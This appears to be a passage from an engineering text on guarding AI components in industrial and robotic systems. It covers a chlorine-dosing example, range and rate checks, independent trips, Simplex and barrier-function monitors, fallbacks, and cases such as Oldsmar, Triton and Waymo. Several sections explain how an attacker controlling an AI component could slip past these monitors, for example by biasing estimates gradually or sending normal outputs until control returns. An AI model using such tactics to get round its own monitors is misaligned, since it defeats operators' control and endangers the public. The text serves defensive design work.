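Suppose the waterworks builds all of this, and an attacker then steals the password for its account with A's supplier. The attacker sets the target to 10 mg/L, and the cloud service sends it to the gateway over the usual encrypted connection. The gateway confirms that the message comes from A and that A may change the target. The firewall lets the command through because it is correctly formed and addresses a permitted tag, and the PLC runs the pump at full dose.

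No network control failed here, since each correctly established who sent the command, where it came from or which value it changed. A stolen account at the supplier is only one way to get such a command through. CISA describes intruders who "live off the land" by using a plant's own tools and protocols to imitate normal operation. This is particularly effective in OT, where old protocols don't check who is sending a command. A false estimate from B would get through in the same way, because the PLC is programmed to accept a number from B.

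As long as A can set the target, the plant needs a check on the value itself, such as a limit that applies no matter who sends it. Stricter network rules would not solve the problem, because A is meant to have that access, and blocking it would mean giving up A.

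## Checking commands before they act

The simplest check on a value is a pair of limits. Suppose the gateway in front of the PLC rejects any target from A below 0.6 or above 2.0 mg/L. As long as the PLC has a correct measurement, it keeps the outlet close to its target, so someone who controls A can move the chlorine only between 0.6 and 2.0, well inside the plant's limits of 0.2 and 4.0. The attacker with the stolen password could waste some chlorine but could no longer endanger the town.

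The limits belong in equipment that A's supplier can't change, because an attacker who controls the cloud service could remove any limit stored there. The gateway should reject a target outside the limits and raise an alarm, not replace it with the nearest permitted value. Replacing a target of 10 with 2.0 would give the attacker as much as the rule permits and hide the clearest sign that something is wrong.

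A range limit blocks the temporary target of 5.0 mg/L that restores chlorine quickly after an interruption, so operators would have to make that change by hand. It also doesn't restrict B, so if B reports half the true concentration while the target is 2.0 mg/L, the outlet will still reach 4.0 mg/L.

### Rate and sequence

A rate limit restricts how fast a value may change. If A's target may move by at most 0.2 mg/L per hour, going from 1.0 to 2.0 takes five hours, which gives operators time to notice. A rate limit alone only delays an attack, because without the range limit the target would still pass 4.0 after 15 hours.

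Rate limits are more useful for B's estimate, because physics determines how fast the true value can change. At 1.0 mg/L, the chlorine level can fall by at most 0.25 mg/L per hour with the pump off and rise by at most 2.25 mg/L per hour at full dose. If the estimate drops from 1.0 to 0.2 within a minute, at least one of those readings is wrong, because the level would take 6.4 hours to fall that far even with the pump off. This check catches an attacker who suddenly starts reporting one-fifth of the true level, but not one who lowers the estimate gradually while the PLC raises the dose to compensate.

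A sequence check tests a command against the messages that came before it, so it can catch a faulty command even when its value looks normal. If A numbers its messages, the gateway can discard one that arrives out of order, such as a "pause" that arrives after the "resume" meant to follow it. The gateway can also require an expiry time for any temporary target, and accept a target of zero only after an operator has put the plant into maintenance mode. If no target arrives, the PLC can keep the last valid one for a fixed period before it switches to a fallback.

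### Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, rise from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. Lye controls the water's acidity but is dangerous at high concentrations. KPBS's *FBI Called In After Hacker Tries To Poison Tampa-Area City's Water* (2021) reports the sheriff's account that an intruder had taken remote control of the operator's computer. The operator quickly reset the value. Officials said that acidity alarms would otherwise have detected the change, and that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers.

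The intrusion may never have happened. Two years later, former city manager Al Braithwaite called it a "non-event" that was over in two minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) reports that the FBI then said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. In CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, the FBI said more cautiously that investigators could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused the incident. The sheriff's office told CyberScoop that the case was still open.

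The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry body, had early on raised the possibility that someone meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and accidentally left the old zeros in place.

Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence about attackers, though officials cited it for years as a leading example. It still supports using range limits, because a maximum of a few hundred parts per million would have rejected 11,100 whether an intruder or a tired employee had entered it.

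### A second measurement

To restrict B, the plant needs another source of information about the chlorine. Suppose it installs an analyser, which measures chlorine in water samples, and the PLC stops using B's estimate whenever the two differ by more than 0.3 mg/L. An attacker can then bias B by up to 0.3 mg/L without detection. With A's target limited to 0.6–2.0 mg/L, the attacker can hold the chlorine no higher than 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 mg/L and no lower than 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 mg/L. So even someone who controls both A and B can't hold the outlet's chlorine level outside the plant's limits without causing a visible disagreement between B and the analyser.

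When two measurements disagree, the PLC can't identify the wrong one from the disagreement alone, but the tank's balance equation can help. If the chlorine started at 1.0 mg/L and the pump has dosed at 3.0 mg/L for four hours, the outlet should now be at about 2.3 mg/L, so a reading of 1.0 is suspect. Chlorine decays in a real tank, so the prediction would be rougher and the plant would need a wider tolerance.

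The analyser is useful as a check only if B doesn't depend on it. A model that estimates one quantity typically uses readings of several others, and the analyser's may well be among them. A fault in the analyser would then move both numbers together, so they would still agree. Two instruments that draw water through the same pipe have a similar weakness, because one blockage leaves both measuring stale water.

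### The independent trip

None of these checks helps if someone loads a bad control program into the PLC. The plant's last protection is the separate device, which has its own analyser and stops the pump when the chlorine reaches a preset level.

If the trip point is 3.0 mg/L and the tank starts at 1.0 mg/L, full dosing reaches the trip point in 4 ln(9/7) hours, or 60 minutes. The outlet would reach 4.0 mg/L after 97 minutes, which leaves 37 minutes for the device to work.

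The device needs some of that time. Water has to travel down the sampling pipe, the analyser has to complete its measurement, and the pump has to stop. If all this takes *d* hours, the latest safe trip point is the level from which *d* hours of full dosing lead exactly to 4.0:

*C*(trip) = 10 − 6e^(*d*/4).

A 15-minute delay gives 3.61 mg/L. A one-hour delay would give 2.30 mg/L, which the plant could reach during permitted operation if B's estimate were slightly off.

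The trip also prevents an attack from starting at a dangerous level, because the device would stop the pump before the attacker could raise the tank to 3.9. At least 37 minutes remain after the chlorine passes the trip point, whatever the attacker does beforehand. The attacker can still hold the outlet at 2.9 indefinitely, which is within the limit but nearly three times the normal level.

A low chlorine reading has to start an action other than stopping the pump, and the right action depends on the plant's fallback.

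### Triton and the loss of independence

In 2017, attackers used malware called Trisis, better known as Triton, against the shutdown system of an oil refinery in the Middle East. The malware altered the software in the memory of the refinery's Triconex safety controllers. A 2022 FBI notice describes Triton as designed to make safety systems stop working or act unsafely.

Those controllers monitored burners and sulphur recovery, and a malfunction could have caused explosions and released toxic gas, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment against Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm*. The campaign began in the company's office network in May 2017 and lasted four months. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the malware had caused a shutdown and that one security company suspected Iran. The United States later charged an employee of a Russian research institute,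 and CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* also attributes the attack to people with ties to that institute.

A shutdown system on separate hardware can still lose its independence. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* identifies two conditions that exposed the refinery. The safety system was connected to the operations network, and a physical key switch on the controllers was set to "program", which permits changes to their software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners of the same equipment to remove the key and store it securely, and to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is set to "program". It also warned owners to clean any laptop that has been on another network before connecting it to the safety network.

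The water plant's device is already separate from the four AI components. It should also have no other network connection, and changing its trip point should require opening a locked box. It doesn't need a learned model or remote updates. A maintenance laptop that also connects to the office network would still give an attacker a way to reach the device.

### False trips

A device that stops the pump needlessly can cause harm, because the chlorine level then falls towards the lower limit. Frequent false trips also tempt staff to disconnect the device.

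A higher trip point makes false trips rarer but leaves less time to respond. The highest level that an attack or accidental error can sustain without causing a disagreement is 2.3 mg/L, so a trip point of 3.0 mg/L leaves a margin of 0.7 mg/L for measurement noise. Lowering the trip point to 2.5 mg/L would gain about 16 minutes but shrink the margin to 0.2 mg/L.

Using several analysers can reduce both false trips and missed hazards. Suppose each analyser has a 1% chance of causing a false trip in a given period and a 1% chance of missing a real hazard, and that their errors are independent.

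| Arrangement | False trip | Missed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One analyser | 1% | 1% |
| Two, and either can trip | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two, and both must agree | 0.01% | 2% |
| Three, and any two can trip | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Only the arrangement with three analysers improves both figures, but the calculation assumes the analysers fail independently. If all three share a sampling pipe that blocks 1% of the time, the chance of missing a hazard is back to about 1%.

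### Simplex

The latest safe trip point is a simple case of the more general problem of deciding how long an untrusted controller can stay in charge before a trusted one can no longer prevent the hazard. The Simplex architecture solves this problem. Researchers proposed it in the 1990s for trying out new controllers on critical systems. It combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge.

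An engineer builds it in four steps:

1. Define the safe set, which contains every state that meets the safety limits.
2. Choose a trusted controller simple enough to analyse.
3. Find the recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep the system in the safe set from then on.
4. Let the untrusted controller run only while its worst possible command, applied until the next chance to switch, would still leave the system in a recoverable state. Otherwise switch.

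The difference between safe and recoverable matters because physical systems have inertia. A car 10 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 m/s hasn't hit anything, so it is in the safe set. But if it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so no controller can prevent the collision.

In the water plant, the safe set runs from 0.2 to 4.0 mg/L. Suppose the trusted controller adds a fixed 1.0 mg/L, which moves the tank steadily towards 1.0 from any level. If it needs 15 minutes to take over, the recoverable states run from 0.21 to 3.61 mg/L. A monitor that checks continuously can wait until the chlorine reaches either limit before switching. If it checks only once an hour, it must allow for an hour and a quarter of full dosing, so it must switch at 1.80 mg/L. That is below the top of A's permitted range, so the monitor would interrupt normal operation.

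### Simplex with learned controllers

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex with neural networks on two machines, one of which was a Furuta pendulum, where a motorised arm has to balance a rod upright. Their September 2025 preprint and 2026 journal article report the same experiments, so they are not independent confirmations.

A small network with 769 adjustable values balanced the pendulum. The monitor combined the two angles and two speeds into an instability index, which is zero at perfect balance. The trusted controller can recover the pendulum while the index is below 1. The monitor switched to the trusted controller when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only after the index had fallen below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching. In the run shown, someone pushed the pendulum, the network's response made it less stable, and the trusted controller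 then restored the balance.

The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and the control loop every 4. The slowest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network took 3.98 milliseconds, barely meeting the deadline. The monitor can also switch if the network's response is late.

However, this monitor checks the current state instead of the predicted one, so it skips part of step 4. The researchers acknowledge that a full guarantee needs a prediction one step ahead. They omitted it because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they report that the omission never caused a failure. They also sampled the edge of the region in simulation while varying the pendulum's properties by 5%. The trusted controller recovered from every state they sampled, which is good evidence for one pendulum but not a proof.

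The second machine was a wheeled rover that had to travel 20 metres along a corridor. A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, took readings ten times a second. The rover can reach 3 m/s, though its network normally commands at most 1 m/s. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person gave permission to continue.

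When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within one LiDAR cycle, a tenth of a second. They then simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover swayed more and came closer to the walls. The monitor slowed it several times, but it completed the course without an emergency stop. The researchers concede that doubling the speed may not count as a proper cyberattack. They recorded no false stops and no missed obstacles, but don't say how many runs they made.

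The team made the side safety zones smaller than the front zone because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger side zones would have caused constant false stops. They considered this safe partly because the network never commands more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover survived at 2 m/s, though the side zones have not been tested at full speed. An engineer who treats a component as untrusted can't rely on its normal behaviour when setting the limits that guard against it.

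The monitor also used the same LiDAR as the network, so by the strict definition it was not an independent check. It protected the rover from the network's errors, but if the LiDAR missed a wall, both would miss it.

### Black-Box Simplex

For a complicated machine, it is difficult to find the recoverable states and to prove that the trusted controller works from all of them. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids both problems by checking one specific plan at a time. The decision module that checks the plans has to be trustworthy, but neither controller does.

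The decision module always holds a stored plan that it has already verified. At each step, the following happens:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A backup controller adds further commands to form a plan that starts with the proposed one and ends somewhere safe.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If every state along the way is safe, and the last command can continue forever without danger, the module stores this plan in place of the old one.
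4. If the new plan fails, or the simulation takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
5. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, because the stored plan is safe at the start, the module replaces it only with another safe plan, and every command comes from the stored plan. This proof assumes that the simulation matches the real machine closely enough and that the module has correct measurements.

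In the tank, a plan might be to apply the current dose for one minute and then add 1.0 mg/L forever. If the current dose is the full dose and the chlorine level starts at 3.97, it peaks just below 4.0 and the plan passes. If the level starts at 3.98, it peaks slightly above 4.0 and the plan fails. A plan that ends with the pump off always fails because the chlorine eventually drops below 0.2, so designers have to consider what happens long after the emergency.

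Mehmood and colleagues ran two sets of simulations. In the first, 12 robots on a circle crossed to the opposite side and had to stay at least 1.7 units apart. The decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and the closest approach was 1.724 units. In the second, F-16 aircraft all flew towards the centre of a circle, using collision-avoidance neural networks designed for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft and no decision module, two came within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With the module and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15.

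The module also interfered with the aircraft's paths less than the networks did on their own. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but caused long detours, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. With the module, the paths were much straighter and the closest approach was 1,600 feet.

Computing time limits this method in practice. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the module made a decision every two seconds. If one computer simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds ahead in that interval. Parallel computing would help. A check that runs out of time is still safe because the old plan remains, but the module would override the main controller more often if checks ran out of time. The aircraft tests also left out sensor errors, which the researchers examined only for the robots.

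### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches from one controller to another. A control barrier function keeps the untrusted controller running but restricts its commands more tightly as the system approaches an unsafe state.

The engineer chooses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. A command is permitted only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* is large, so it may fall quickly. At the edge, *h* is zero and may not fall at all. Even if every command uses the full allowance, *h* shrinks as e^(−α*t*), which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. When the controller proposes a forbidden command, the software usually substitutes the closest permitted one.

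For the upper chlorine limit, let *h* = 4 − *C* and α = 0.5 per hour. The balance equation gives d*h*/d*t* = −(*u* − *C*)/4, so the condition becomes

(*u* − *C*)/4 ≤ 0.5(4 − *C*), or *u* ≤ 8 − *C*.

The pump may add up to 7 mg/L when the tank is at 1.0, up to 5 at 3.0, and up to 4 at the limit. If an attacker always doses the maximum allowed, the outlet reaches 2.67 mg/L after 97 minutes and 3.99 after 12 hours. An unrestricted full dose would bring it to 4.0 in 97 minutes. The barrier keeps the water within the limit but not near the target, so a plant that wants a margin has to build it into *h*, for example by using 3 − *C*.

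The value of α determines how early the restriction starts. With α = 0.25, *C* drops out and the condition simplifies to *u* ≤ 4. If the pump could add no more than 4 mg/L, the outlet could never exceed 4.0, and the plant would need no software or measurement to ensure it. Fitting a smaller pump would therefore give stronger protection than any of the checks above, but recovery would be slower. Raising the tank from 0.1 to 1.0 mg/L takes 23 minutes with the present pump and would take 63 with the smaller one. The engineer would also have to consider low flow, because a pump sized to add 4 mg/L at 500 m³/h would add 10 mg/L at 200 m³/h.

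With α = 0.5, by contrast, the barrier depends on the measurement. If it uses B's estimate, and B reports one-fifth of the true value, then when the tank is at 5.0 the estimate is 1.0 and the barrier permits a dose of 7. It therefore never interferes with the 5.0 that the PLC is adding. The mathematics is correct, but the barrier would be limiting B's estimate rather than the true value in the tank.

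Mehmood and colleagues also point out that software using barrier functions generally has to solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the closest permitted command. With several constraints, there may be no solution, or the software may not find one in time. The tank avoids this because adding 1.0 mg/L satisfies both the upper and the lower limit from any safe level. A vehicle between two moving obstacles may have no command that satisfies all its constraints.

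### When the guard needs AI to see

The water plant's guard can check commands easily because an analyser measures chlorine directly. A guard for a self-driving car needs data on where the pedestrians are. The best systems for finding pedestrians use learned models, so the guard may need the same kind of component it is supposed to protect against.

Conventional software can check whether a planned movement is safe, given a description of the surroundings. But if a learned model produced the description and left out a pedestrian, the check will approve a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this the central difficulty. Several published safety systems for cars have this weakness because they use the same description as the main driving system.

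The table condenses their comparison of designs. "Assured" means that there are good reasons, beyond testing, to believe the guard will work.

| What the guard relies on | Bloomfield and Rushby's assessment |
|---|---|
| Conventional sensors and software of its own | Assured, but its interventions may be crude or too frequent |
| The main system's AI-made description | Not assurable |
| A separate AI-made description | Not assurable unless something compares the two |
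| One description that several different AI systems build together | Weakly assured |
| The same joint description, with a conventional guard as backup | Assured, with fewer interventions by the backup |

Using several different models is less of a solution than it seems, because nobody can feasibly show that they fail independently, and some scenes are hard for every model. For example, the ball misled two robot models of different designs.

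Combining the models' outputs can also introduce errors. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to arrange guards in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. The limitation system makes shutdowns rare, and only the shutdown system has to provide the strongest assurance. A car could similarly have a main AI system, a second AI system concerned only with safety, and a conventional emergency brake. If the main system saw a cardboard box in the road and planned to drive over it, the second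 system could change lanes early. Without the second system, the emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car abruptly.

In this arrangement, the evidence about the AI layers can be weak, since they only have to reduce the number of emergency stops. But it still depends on a conventional brake that recognises every serious hazard, and no such brake exists yet. In tests that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, current emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against sideways collisions at junctions. One study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and sudden braking is the right response to only some of them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several conventional guards, each for a narrow situation such as slow traffic or motorway driving, with a reliable detector to choose between them. This is a research proposal, and the detector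 would also need to perceive the road.

Where possible, changing the task is more dependable. A drone that must stay inside a certain area needs only a conventional navigation system to guard it. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track doesn't have to recognise pedestrians. A fence around a warehouse robot arm can improve safety more than a second camera.

The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024) asks whether "guardrail", a word people apply to almost any control on an AI system, is too simple. It looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, particularly for general-purpose AI. This advice doesn't solve the perception problem, but it makes the problem easier to spot. Once designers have to state which hazard a guard covers and what the guard uses to detect it, they can't easily claim that a guard is independent when it relies on the main system's cameras.

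The problem is becoming more pressing as robots and vehicles adopt large general-purpose models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer beneath such models, with a monitor and a verified safe controller. They want perception software to report "unknown" when conditions are outside those it was designed for, so that the monitor can react before a wrong description reaches the controller. Their paper is a research agenda, and the proposal works only if the software can detect such conditions. A model that is confidently wrong, as GPT-4o was about the printed signs, would not report "unknown".

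## Choosing a local fallback and returning from it

When a monitor rejects an AI component's output, or no output arrives, something else has to run the process. A local fallback is a simpler, on-site way of operating that works without the AI component or its network. An engineer can choose from five main kinds of fallback.

| Fallback | When it is suitable | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | Short interruptions in a slow process | The last value was already wrong, or conditions change |
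| Use a fixed recipe | One setting is safe under a wide range of conditions | Conditions leave that range |
| Return to conventional control | A proven control loop exists that doesn't need the AI | The loop shares a sensor, host or program with the AI |
| Operate by hand | Slow processes with trained staff on site | Too few staff, or staff who are out of practice |
| Stop | The stopped process is harmless | The process keeps changing after the equipment stops |

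Whether holding the last value is safe depends on which value the plant holds. If A stops sending targets, the PLC can keep using the last one. The gateway accepts only targets between 0.6 and 2.0 mg/L, so the town is safe as long as the measurement is right.

Holding B's last estimate is dangerous. Suppose B freezes at 0.9 mg/L while the target is 1.0. The PLC raises the dose, but the estimate never moves, so the dose keeps rising until the pump reaches its 10 mg/L maximum. The outlet then passes 4.0 mg/L within 97 minutes. Holding the last dose avoids this, but the last dose may have been unusual. If B failed while the pump was at full dose to bring the tank up from 0.1 mg/L, holding that dose would take the outlet past 4.0 mg/L two hours later.

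A fixed recipe is a setting that engineers work out in advance, so it doesn't depend on what was happening just before the failure. Conventional control, unlike a fixed recipe, responds to a measurement. In the water plant, the PLC would compare the analyser's reading with a target of 1.0 mg/L, as it could have before anyone installed B.

Google described a fallback to conventional control in 2018, when it let a cloud-based AI system run the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes the system chose settings that it predicted would save energy, and a local control system checked them before applying them. Operators could switch from AI control to the site's existing rules at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. The fallback was credible because the data centres had already run on those rules for years, and losing the AI mainly meant higher electricity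 bills. A plant designed around AI from the start would not have that operating history.

### Conditions for a fallback

Detecting the failure, deciding what to do and switching to the fallback must together take less than the process safety time. A person can do this fast enough for the chlorine tank but not for the balancing pendulum, where the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds.

The fallback must also work without the AI component's network, sensors and credentials. The engineer can test this quickly on the graph of influence paths by deleting the component, its host, its network connection and everything that shares a password with any of them, then checking whether a path still leads from a working measurement or a stored setting to the pump. The network matters most for components that run in the cloud, such as A.

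The fallback must last until someone has repaired the system, which can take much longer than engineers expect. In a SANS Institute survey of 696 people who work with industrial control systems, only 27% said they could bring their most critical facility back online within a day (Help Net Security, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, 2026). The longest shutdown in the survey lasted a year (Infosecurity Magazine, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, 2026). Repairs also tend to take longer after an attack than after a fault, because staff have to find out what else the intruder changed.

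CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of performance. They want existing safety and incident procedures to explain how to bypass or replace the AI. They also suggest that vendor contracts specify when AI features can be switched off, and that the operator should control the switch. Without such a clause, the waterworks might need permission from A's supplier to stop using A.

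### Stopping the pump or fixing the dose

The water plant's separate device stops the pump when the chlorine reaches 3.0 mg/L. This prevents an overdose, but water keeps flowing through the tank. The level follows *C*(*t*) = 3.0e^(−*t*/4), so it reaches the lower limit after

4 ln(3.0/0.2) = 10.8 hours.

If the device stops the pump at 8 pm, the town's disinfection becomes doubtful at about 6:50 the next morning. If a faulty analyser caused the stop and the tank was really at its normal 1.0 mg/L, disinfection becomes doubtful after only 6.4 hours. Stopping the pump is therefore a safe state only for a limited time, and the plant can rely on it only if someone is certain to arrive within that time.

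A fixed dose of 1.0 mg/L has no such limit. Starting from 3.0 mg/L, the level follows

*C*(*t*) = 1.0 + 2.0e^(−*t*/4).

It falls towards 1.0 mg/L and never crosses either limit. It falls more slowly than with the pump off, taking 9.2 hours to reach 1.2 mg/L, but the water is fit to send out the whole time.

A dose of 1.0 mg/L also raises a level that is too low, so the device can respond to low and high readings with the same action. False trips also become much less serious, because an unnecessary switch to that dose hurts nobody.

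The fixed dose must not come from the PLC, since bad control logic could change it. Suppose the pump has a dial in a locked box, set to deliver 500 grams of chlorine an hour, and the device can switch the pump from the PLC to the dial. At the normal flow of 500 m³/h, this adds 1.0 mg/L. The dose per hour is fixed, so the concentration rises when the flow drops. The chlorine concentration at the outlet would settle above 4.0 mg/L only if the flow stayed below 125 m³/h, and below 0.2 mg/L only if it stayed above 2,500 m³/h. The dial therefore works without a flow meter over a twentyfold range of flows, though the range would be narrower in a real plant because chlorine decays and dirty water uses it up faster. The fallback uses 12 kg of chlorine a day, so the stock on site also limits how long it can last.

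Stopping the pump is still useful as a second stage, in case the dial is wrong or the switch fails. If the device takes 15 minutes to act after the reading reaches 3.0 mg/L, a full dose raises the tank only to 3.42 mg/L before control switches to the dial. A reading of 3.5 therefore means the first stage has failed. From there, the tank takes another 19 minutes to reach 4.0 at a full dose, which is just enough time for the device to stop the pump.

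The table gives a fallback for each failure.

| What has failed | Fallback | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The PLC uses a stored target of 1.0 mg/L | Very little; the plant loses A's savings |
| B | The PLC uses the analyser's reading | B can no longer reveal an error in the analyser |
| C | Operators read the full alarm list, and engineers write their own control logic | Staff time |
| D | Staff service the pump every month | The cost of unnecessary services |
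| The PLC, or every measurement it uses | The pump runs on its dial | Large changes in flow, and the chlorine stock |
| The dial as well | The device stops the pump | About 11 hours from 3.5 mg/L |

### When a simple default is unsafe

A fixed setting works for the tank because the tank changes slowly and 1.0 mg/L suits nearly every situation. Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Chameleon*, argue that such fallbacks don't work for drones and other robotic vehicles. Halting the software in flight can make a drone crash, and rebooting takes too long. Replacing part of the software with a default value, as they say Simplex does, removes a function the vehicle may need.

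An alternative is to replace the compromised software with a model trained to imitate it. Chameleon divides a vehicle's software into compartments, each holding closely related functions and their data. It identifies each compartment's inputs and outputs, then trains a small model to reproduce the relationship between them. When a detector reports an attack on a compartment, Chameleon switches that compartment off and runs the model in its place.

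The copy can survive the attack because it works differently from the original software. These attacks corrupt memory, for example by sending a message longer than the software was written to handle. The copy is a model that does arithmetic on a fixed number of values, so the same message is unlikely to affect it. A second instance of the original software would not help, because it would have the same flaw.

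Salehi and Pattabiraman tested Chameleon on four simulated and three real vehicles. Across five missions under attack, the vehicles ended up an average of 7.8 metres from their destinations with Chameleon, compared with 48.2 metres with Gecko, an earlier method that substitutes default values. They counted any distance over 10 metres as a failure. On the real vehicles, Chameleon slowed the software by 8.5% on average.

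These results are strong evidence against using arbitrary default values in a moving vehicle, but weaker evidence against Simplex. Engineers choose a Simplex controller because they can show that it keeps the system safe, whereas a default value has no such guarantee. The experiment also measured whether vehicles reached their destinations, so a drone that landed safely halfway would fail, even though landing may be what a safety engineer wants.

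Chameleon also depends on something to detect the attack and identify the right compartment, on clean training data, and on the most privileged software being trustworthy. It does not address false sensor readings.

Chameleon uses AI as the fallback for conventional software, which reverses the usual arrangement. It would not help much with B, because a model trained to copy B would also copy any bias an attacker had planted in B's training data, and would need the same independent checks as B. A learned copy is most useful where conventional software is the part at risk and no simple controller can keep the machine safe.

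### Returning to AI control

Leaving the fallback too early can restart the problem. In the original Simplex design, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. This is safe, but the plant would lose the benefits of the AI for good after a single brief error.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, add rules for an automatic return. The condition for returning must be stricter than the mere absence of a reason to leave, otherwise the system may switch back and forth. They give two versions:

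- The monitor simulates the next stretch of operation with the AI in charge, and returns control only if the AI would not trigger another switch in that time.
- The monitor returns control when the system is a set distance inside the boundary at which it would switch away.

(Their formula for the second version takes the greatest distance to the boundary instead of the smallest, which is probably a slip.)

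The system also retrains the neural network while the trusted controller is in control. The network runs in shadow mode, so its proposed commands are not carried out. A simulation predicts what each command would have done, and the training penalises commands from which the trusted controller could not have recovered.

Phan and colleagues tested such penalties by training networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In one method, a guard replaced each bad command with a good one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own bad command, with a penalty. In 1,000 tests without a guard, networks trained the first way gave an unrecoverable command every time, and those trained the second way never did. Good results with a guard are therefore poor evidence that a component is ready to work with less protection.

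Automatic return is reasonable when an ordinary error caused the switch, but it is unsafe after a compromise. An attacker who controls A can satisfy both of Phan and colleagues' conditions by sending normal targets until A regains control. Retraining can make matters worse if falsified measurements teach the network the wrong behaviour. Their method assumes that both controllers have access to the true state of the system.

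In the tank example, a stricter threshold for returning to A and B greatly reduces switching but does not stop the attack. Suppose the plant switches to the fixed dose at 3.0 mg/L and returns to A and B as soon as the level drops below 3.0. If an attacker still makes the PLC demand the full dose, the two modes alternate and the chlorine hovers around 3.0. If the plant instead waits until the level has fallen to 1.2, each period on the fixed dose lasts 9.2 hours. The attacker then needs 55 minutes to bring the level back to 3.0, so the cycle repeats about every ten hours, and the chlorine still averages about 1.8 mg/L. The plant should therefore also limit automatic returns, for example to one a day, after which a person has to decide whether to return.

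After a simple fault, such as a lost connection to A, the shift supervisor can authorise the return. After a suspected compromise, whoever is responsible for the plant's security should have to agree as well. A's supplier can provide evidence but should not make the decision, since its own systems may be the source of the trouble. The people deciding need to know that:

- Staff have found the cause and removed it.
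- The model file matches an approved version from before the intrusion, and its training records also date from before then.
- Staff have replaced every password the intruder could have seen.
- The component has run in shadow mode for at least a day, so that the test includes the daily rise and fall in demand.
- The limits, the analysers and the separate device all still work.

Shadow mode is a better test for B than for A. Staff can compare B's estimates with the analyser's readings, but A's targets have no effect until the PLC uses them. A could therefore return in stages, with a permitted range of 0.9–1.1 mg/L for the first week. Its first target should equal the current one, so that the handover doesn't disturb the process.

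### When a whole fleet needs help

A fallback can work well for one machine and fail when many machines need it at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), nearly a third of the city lost power.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for a "confirmation check" before they proceed. In a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions during a major power outage. But a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars had to wait for an answer. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly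 on the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. That may be right, but the company has an obvious interest in this explanation.

Staff who can keep up with independent requests can still develop a backlog when a common cause makes many cars ask for help at once. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car needs help once every ten hours, and the staff can answer 150 requests an hour. They normally receive 100. If a power cut makes 300 cars ask within the same ten minutes, the last car waits nearly two hours.

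Waymo's next fallback was to tell the cars to pull over and park, and it then brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. A single parked taxi is harmless, but the *Stanford CIS* commentary describes robotaxis that blocked other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

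Waymo announced a software update to let its cars cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out, along with better emergency procedures. Fewer requests to remote staff would mean a shorter queue. But each request presumably had some safety value, and the update gives up some of these checks by making the cars rely more on their own software.

The water plant has a similar problem with A. If A's supplier fails, every waterworks that uses the service needs its fallback on the same day. A target stored in each plant's own PLC works however many plants need it. A plan to phone the supplier's engineers, or a contractor who serves the whole region, could fail as Waymo's confirmation checks did, because many plants would be calling at once.

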